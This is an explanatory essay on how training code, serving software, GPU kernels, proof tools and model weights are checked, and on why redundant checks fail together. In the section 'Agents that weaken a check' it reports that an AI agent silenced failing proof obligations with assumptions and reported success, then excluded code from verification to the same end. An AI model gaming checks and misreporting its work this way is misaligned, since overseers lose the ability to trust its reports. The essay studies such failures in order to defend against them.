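
Google's figures give a rough idea of the risk. If one chip in a thousand is bad and a bad chip makes an error every 1,200 hours, a one-hour check on a randomly chosen chip has slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of any error. For two independent chips, the chance that both make an error is below one in a trillion (10^-12). Under the more pessimistic assumption that a bad chip always accepts invalid proofs, the risk is the chance that every chip used is bad, which is one in a million for two chips and 10^-12 for four. Keeping the total risk at 1% over a billion changes requires a rate of about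 10^-11 per change, so four chips would be enough.

Repeating the proof check on several machines guards against hardware faults during the check, but a fault in the chip that runs the verified program can still make the program fail.

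## An AI system's own software and weights

Verified compilers, kernels and chips are of limited use if the AI system running on them has faults of its own. Such a system has four main parts:

| Part | What it does | Possible specification | Checks that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Scores the model's output and adjusts the weights | The formulas of the training method | Review, comparison with an older or simpler version, proof |
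| Numerical libraries and GPU programs | Multiply matrices and do other bulk arithmetic | The right result within a tolerance, with no conflicts between parallel threads | Tests, proof |
| Serving software | Sends each request to a server, runs the model and picks each *token* (a word or part of one) | The same probabilities as a reference version, on the right server | Tests, monitoring of live traffic, proof of some components |
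| Weights | Determine how the model behaves | None for behaviour as a whole | Evaluations, proofs of narrow properties |

Serving software that meets its specification perfectly will run a badly trained model faithfully, bad answers included.

### The reversed reward of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how OpenAI trained versions of GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. A second model learned from human comparisons to give each text a score, r. Training then maximised

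R = r − β log(π / ρ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a positive constant. The second term is a penalty that keeps the model's output close to natural language.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward R. The same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from natural language, and because the two reversals cancelled out, the penalty still worked. Without the second reversal, the model would have been rewarded for drifting and would probably have produced gibberish. Instead, training maximised −r − β log(π / ρ), and the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else,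 however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the bug only after the run had finished.

A reviewer could have caught the bug, but a minus sign is easy to overlook in a large reorganisation. A differential test would have been more reliable, because reorganising code should not change its results. If the score r is 2 and the penalty is 0.3, the old code gives 1.7 and the new code gives −2.3. Any text with a nonzero score would have exposed the bug.

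A proof would also have worked, since the formula completely specifies this step, but it would have had to cover the code that uses R. Many training libraries minimise a quantity instead of maximising it, so programmers reverse the sign once on purpose, and a proof about the formula alone would miss a second reversal in that code.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest a different safeguard, which is to let any human rater stop the training. This works even when the code is correct. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven other domains. The outcome resembles the 2019 error, but the fault was in the data, so checking the code would not have found it.

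### Three faults in Claude's serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

- *Wrong servers.* From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it took until September 18 to reach every platform.
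- *Corrupted output.* On August 25, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.
- *A miscompiled sampling step.* New code released in late August triggered a compiler bug that could drop the most likely token. Anthropic withdrew the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12.

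The third fault began with an earlier problem. To write a token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random among the most likely ones. The servers calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most likely. For instance, 0.3001 and 0.3010 round to the same number in this 16-bit format but differ in 32 bits. As a result, the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the selection.

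Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had been hiding another bug. That bug was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method may make small mistakes among the less likely tokens, but the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear.

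Checking the source code would not have helped, because the compiler introduced the bug. A differential test could have exposed it by comparing the approximate method with an exact one on the real chips at many batch sizes. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which turned out to be fast enough.

The other two faults look easier to catch. The rule that short requests never go to the long-input servers is precise, so engineers could prove that the routing code follows it or monitor for violations. A proof about source code might not have covered the wrong setting, but comparing the token probabilities with those from another type of chip would probably have exposed it.

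Anthropic's tests mostly measured the quality of whole answers. Claude often recovers from a single wrong token, so the scores hardly showed the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Testing the probabilities directly would avoid both problems.

### Rounding and tolerances

Comparing numerical programs is harder than it sounds, because rounding can make two correct programs give different results. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

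(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the sum. A fast GPU program splits a long sum among many threads, which changes the grouping. A specification that required exactly the same result as a simple loop would rule out most fast programs, so engineers usually require only that the result be within some tolerance of the exact sum.

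Proving this requires a bound on the rounding error for every permitted input. When a program adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 0.02% of that sum. In the 16-bit format on Anthropic's servers, u is 1/256 and the bound is 16 times that sum, which is useless. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

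Even a proved tolerance doesn't guarantee the same answer from a language model. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

### Verifying AI-written GPU programs

AI agents now write many GPU programs, and researchers have tried both reviewing these programs and proving them correct. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), language models look for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and only the programs they rate highest are tested on a real GPU. This saves time because compiling each program takes at least a minute, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected programs are correct.

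*ProofWright* (2025) uses language models to drive automatic provers and adds about three minutes per program. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) report in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* that ProofWright's proofs about results treat the numbers as integers or exact real numbers. A language model, which can make mistakes, also translates each program into the proof assistant's language.

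Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, leave the translation to fixed code, but they also use exact arithmetic. Their system compares a GPU program with a reference written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks:

1. The translator turns the program into Lean, using definitions of each GPU operation that the researchers have tested against real GPUs.
2. The system proves that there is no *data race*, in which one thread writes to a location while another reads or writes it.
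3. An agent divides the program into segments and proves that the divided version behaves like the original.
4. Agents prove that the segments together compute the same function as the PyTorch reference.

The second step can find faults that tests miss. In one example, a matrix multiplication program of about 300 lines is missing one *barrier*, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. A thread may then overwrite data that another is still reading. On a given GPU the reads may always happen to finish first, so the program passes every test. But the proof fails, and the failure points to two threads that use the same memory location.

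With the open-weight model GLM 5.3, the system verified 10 of 12 programs for single operations, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it verified all five more complicated ones. It also rejected all 42 programs in which the researchers had planted a fault. It verified nine of ten programs from public libraries, some of which companies use to serve language models. The tenth had a data race, which was harmless because the program never uses the value it reads. The researchers had slightly changed the behaviour of nine of these ten programs, for example by using 32-bit positions instead of 64-bit ones, which slightly weakens the results.

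The proofs don't cover rounding or overflow. They also don't show that a program stays within its allocated memory, because the model of the GPU has unlimited memory. The system rejects programs with asynchronous operations, which many of the fastest GPU programs use. It also takes a lot of computation. GLM 5.3 processed an average of about 315 million input tokens for each single-operation program that it verified in PTX, a low-level GPU language.

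Browne and colleagues keep rounding in their proofs and require each program's result to match the reference exactly, not just within a tolerance. Claude Opus 5 wrote GPU programs for 30 tasks and proved all 30 equivalent to their references. For 22 of them, it also completed a separate proof of memory and thread safety. GPT-5.6 Terra completed both proofs for 11 tasks.

Several rejected programs had faults that would not exist with exact numbers. One was supposed to replace negative numbers with 0, but it left "negative zero", a separate floating-point value, unchanged, which rarely matters. Another used a function that ignores "not a number", the value that marks an invalid calculation, while the reference passes it on. That fault could hide a serious error elsewhere.

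The equivalence proofs cover a version of each program that runs one step at a time, and people have to trust the translation into that version. They also treat functions such as the exponential as unknown and assume that the GPU and the reference compute them identically. The standard is so strict that a program that adds numbers in a faster order can fail even if its error is negligible. Neither group proves that a program's rounded result stays within a tolerance, which is what engineers usually want.

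### Proofs about weights

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model does well on examples; nobody writes the weights to a specification. Even flawless training code can still produce a harmful model if the data or the reward is bad.

Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for this. A typical property is that a network gives an image the same label even if every pixel changes by a small amount. The proof covers all these changes, but only for one image, and it does not show that the label is right.

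The tools work out a range for each number inside the network. Suppose a tiny network takes an input x, computes a = 2x and b = x, and outputs a − b − 0.5. We want to prove that the output is positive whenever x is between 0.8 and 1.2:

- The range of a is 1.6 to 2.4, and the range of b is 0.8 to 1.2. The output is therefore at least 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which doesn't prove the property.
- The true minimum is 0.3. The estimate is too low because a and b cannot take those two values at the same time.
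- If we split the inputs at 1.0, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.1 for the lower half and 0.3 for the upper half. This proves the property.

In a large network, the number of pieces can double with each split. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needs fewer splits because it tracks how each number depends on the input.

The competition's networks are small by current standards. One benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights each, and another uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion. The tools ran on at most one GPU, with up to 24 gigabytes of memory, so more hardware would let them handle somewhat larger networks. But for a language model, the bigger problem is the lack of a specification, because nobody can express "never gives dangerous advice" as a range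 of permitted numbers.

Rounding also causes trouble here, because many of the tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the real network rounds. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit can therefore be valid on one system but not on another.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Another approach is to check an AI's actions instead of its weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The paper argues that tests alone are not enough because conditions change after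 deployment, and because an AI might recognise a test and behave differently.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. The Perseverance Mars lander's software was guaranteed to be free of certain internal bugs, but nobody could prove that the lander would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

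Dickson considers the most serious AI threats too complicated to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require detailed initial measurements and a simulation of the whole body, with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson doubts that AI will close this gap before AI itself becomes dangerous. Even with a proof about a machine, buyers could not easily tell whether the machine in front of them was the one the proof described.

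Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Checking that none of a virus's proteins can get it through a human cell membrane could be enough to show that the virus cannot infect people. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system. Martinez Suñe adds that the proposal never depended on a failure rate of zero.

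A commenter on Ammann's post says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still fits. The commenter also considers useful models of this kind infeasible, which is harder to answer. Checking cell membranes is much easier than simulating a body, but someone would still have to show that the check never misses a dangerous protein, and a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids.

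The two sides agree more about software. Dickson expects code verification to remain worthwhile for powerful AI systems. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would widen to include software and hardware verification, with a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a possible first demonstration. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general verification tools, and that its first applications would be in cybersecurity. The reasons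 were unexpectedly fast AI progress and a lower chance of international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verifiers. The change moves the programme towards the kind of verification that Dickson expects to work, but it does not show that Dickson was right, because neither reason concerns the difficulty of modelling the world.

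## How the checks combine and what they miss together

Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of faults. Together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose 2% of faults rest on an assumption that all three checks share, so none of the checks can find them. The checks then let through that 2% plus 0.1% of the rest, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as much.

A *common-cause fault* is one that several checks miss because they share an assumption. A fourth check that shares the assumption would lower the total only from 2.1% to 2.01%, while one that doesn't would lower it to 0.21%, even if it also misses 10% of faults. When choosing another check, it therefore helps to consider what it assumes as well as how many faults it finds.

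### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In *N-version programming*, the software counterpart of triple redundancy, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

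Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those tests.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one version. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Neither mistake came from the specification. The shared faults also involved versions from both universities, so separate teaching did not prevent them.

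The experiment covered one small program, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

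*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

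The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle with a radius of 5 contains them all. Using another programming language often did not help, as 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

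Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes. This cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of its group could outvote. Without that program, the original average was about 173, so voting helped much less with the others. Voting removed the unusual faults but left the common one. The groups that failed at all averaged 416 failures and never had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs.

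Testing whether programs fail independently becomes impractical at very low failure rates. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion runs. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where reliability matters most.

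### Shared errors between language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems. Significantly more often than chance predicts, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together on ordinary inputs, and 71.8% did on extreme inputs. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of that possible gain. No combination did better than the strongest model alone.

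Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of them had the same fault of using a grid's size and ignoring its layout.

Shared errors are especially harmful when the wrong answers are identical, because neither a vote nor a differential test can detect them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the rate of matching wrong answers was 87%, and that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

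Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, even when different companies built them. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results. On the coding tasks, weak models often wrote programs too slow for large inputs, a simple fault that the strongest models avoided. But Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so it is unclear how many coding errors today's leading models share.

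A program and its tests can also share a mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the same models write tests for them. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as its faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the task description. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

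The number of tests and the amount of code they covered did not explain the difference. In many cases, tests based on the description triggered the fault less often, but they were more likely to expect the right output. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Similarly, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. A fresh session made little difference in code review, where the reviewer has to read the code anyway. It seems more valuable for writing tests, because the tester can work from the specification without seeing the code.

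### Proofs, test vectors and a real peer

Checks of different kinds usually share fewer assumptions than several copies of the same check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada. The verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Agents wrote everything except a hash map of about 1,800 lines. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' modules.

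The proofs establish much more for some modules than for others:

- *The code computes the right function.* This applies to the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption, the X25519 method for agreeing on keys, the human-written hash map and the parts of a certificate authority that read incoming data.
- *The code is free of run-time errors.* This is all that the proofs show for the methods designed to withstand quantum computers, such as ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and for the software that handles SSH, TLS 1.3 and IKEv2 connections. They rule out overflows, access outside an array and the use of uninitialised data, but the code could still compute the wrong result.

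Two defects got past these proofs. FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The encoder met all its proof obligations and passed the official test vectors (inputs with known outputs) for that size. The test vectors for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. Both sides derive their keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped the middle two. When the program communicated with OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the opening exchange succeeded because it does not depend on that order, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had tested the program only against another copy of the same program, both copies would have made the same swap and the test would probably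 have passed.

A proof of the right function would have caught either defect, but only if the specification had come from the standard rather than from the agent's misreading of it. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications for this purpose. The project also tested whether running time depends on secret data, because its proofs do not cover timing.

### Agents that weaken a check

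While working on ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it told the verifier to assume they were true and reported success. The supervisor noticed this during review. Philipp then added a rule to the agent's instructions against using assumptions to silence obligations that fail because of weak code or specifications.

The agent stopped doing this but began excluding code from verification in many places instead. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because the verifier cannot handle some code, such as the part that opens network connections. The rule is therefore still enforced by instructions and human review. It would probably be more reliable to list every assumption and exclusion automatically and compare that list with one that people have approved. The xv6 project caught an added axiom with a similar report.

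Philipp estimates from one comparison that the agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior developer took about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while supervising the agent took about six hours. This is a factor of 40, which Philipp lowers to 20 to allow for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and it doesn't measure the work of proving that FrodoKEM computes the right function. Still, even a much smaller reduction would make this kind of proof practical for far more software.

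### Bugs at the edge of verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines. One was Chapar, the key-value store whose specification researchers later gave to AI agents. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
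|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and users | 11 | A duplicated network packet overwrote a newer value with an older one |
| Specifications and assertions | 2 | An assertion could never fail because it repeated the condition just before it |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved any program if the prover crashed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported bugs in the corresponding protocols within a year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked. However, one of the 11 bugs crashed code generated from a verified program, because the proof did not limit how much memory the code used.

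The software package contained a prover that crashed because its libraries were incompatible. The build tool in the same package had a particularly dangerous bug: it stopped reading the prover's output before the message about the crash, so it would approve even a program that asserted something false. A simple defence is to regularly give the verification tools a false statement and confirm that they reject it. Planting false statements in each module would probably also have exposed the build settings that skipped some of Cryspen's proofs.

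Fonseca and colleagues attribute the strength of verification to redundancy. A verified component can violate its intended properties only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching one. Matching bugs are rare when the two are unrelated, although the false Collatz proof got past two Lean checkers through separate bugs. The SWE-Proof results suggest that matching bugs are more likely when one agent writes both the code and the specification.

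### What each layer leaves to trust

When checks on one layer are independent, their chances of missing a fault multiply. The risks from different layers add up, because a fault in any layer can make the program fail. If each of six layers has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that its checks missed, the total risk is at most 0.6%. Making one layer ten times safer lowers that limit only to 0.51%, so effort is usually best spent on the weakest layer. In lean-zip, for example, the compression was proved, and the weakest layer was the unproved archive and runtime code.

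Tests and proofs also complement each other. In *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026) turn counterexamples from failed proofs into tests. They also point out that a proof is valuable only if the compiler and hardware preserve the program's meaning, and that tests can check whether they do.

| Layer | Check | Faults it removes | Assumption left |
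|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Planted faults, sample inputs, adversarial auditors | Conditions that are too weak, too strong or vacuous | Somebody thought of every property that matters |
| Source code | Review | Some faults of any kind | The reviewer understood the purpose and made a real effort |
| Source code | Tests | Failures on the inputs tried | Real inputs resemble the tests, and the expected outputs are right |
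| Source code | Proof | All violations of the specification | The specification, axioms and connecting code are right |
| Proof checker | Several checkers, a list of axioms, a verified checker | False proofs that exploit a bug in one checker | The checkers share no bug, and the logic is consistent |
| Compiler and runtime libraries | Proved compiler, translation validation, proof about machine code | Miscompilations | The instruction set model and any unproved libraries are right |
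| Operating system | Proof of the kernel | Kernel faults that break the proved properties | The processor and devices behave as the proof assumes |
| Processor design and microcode | Proof against the instruction set model | Instructions that give wrong results | The model is right, and microcode updates preserve the proof |
| Physical chip | Screening, checksums, repeated runs on separate machines | Most wrong results from defects and flipped bits | The machines do not share a defect |
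| Model weights | Evaluations, proofs of narrow properties | Bad behaviour in the cases covered | The model behaves similarly in other cases |
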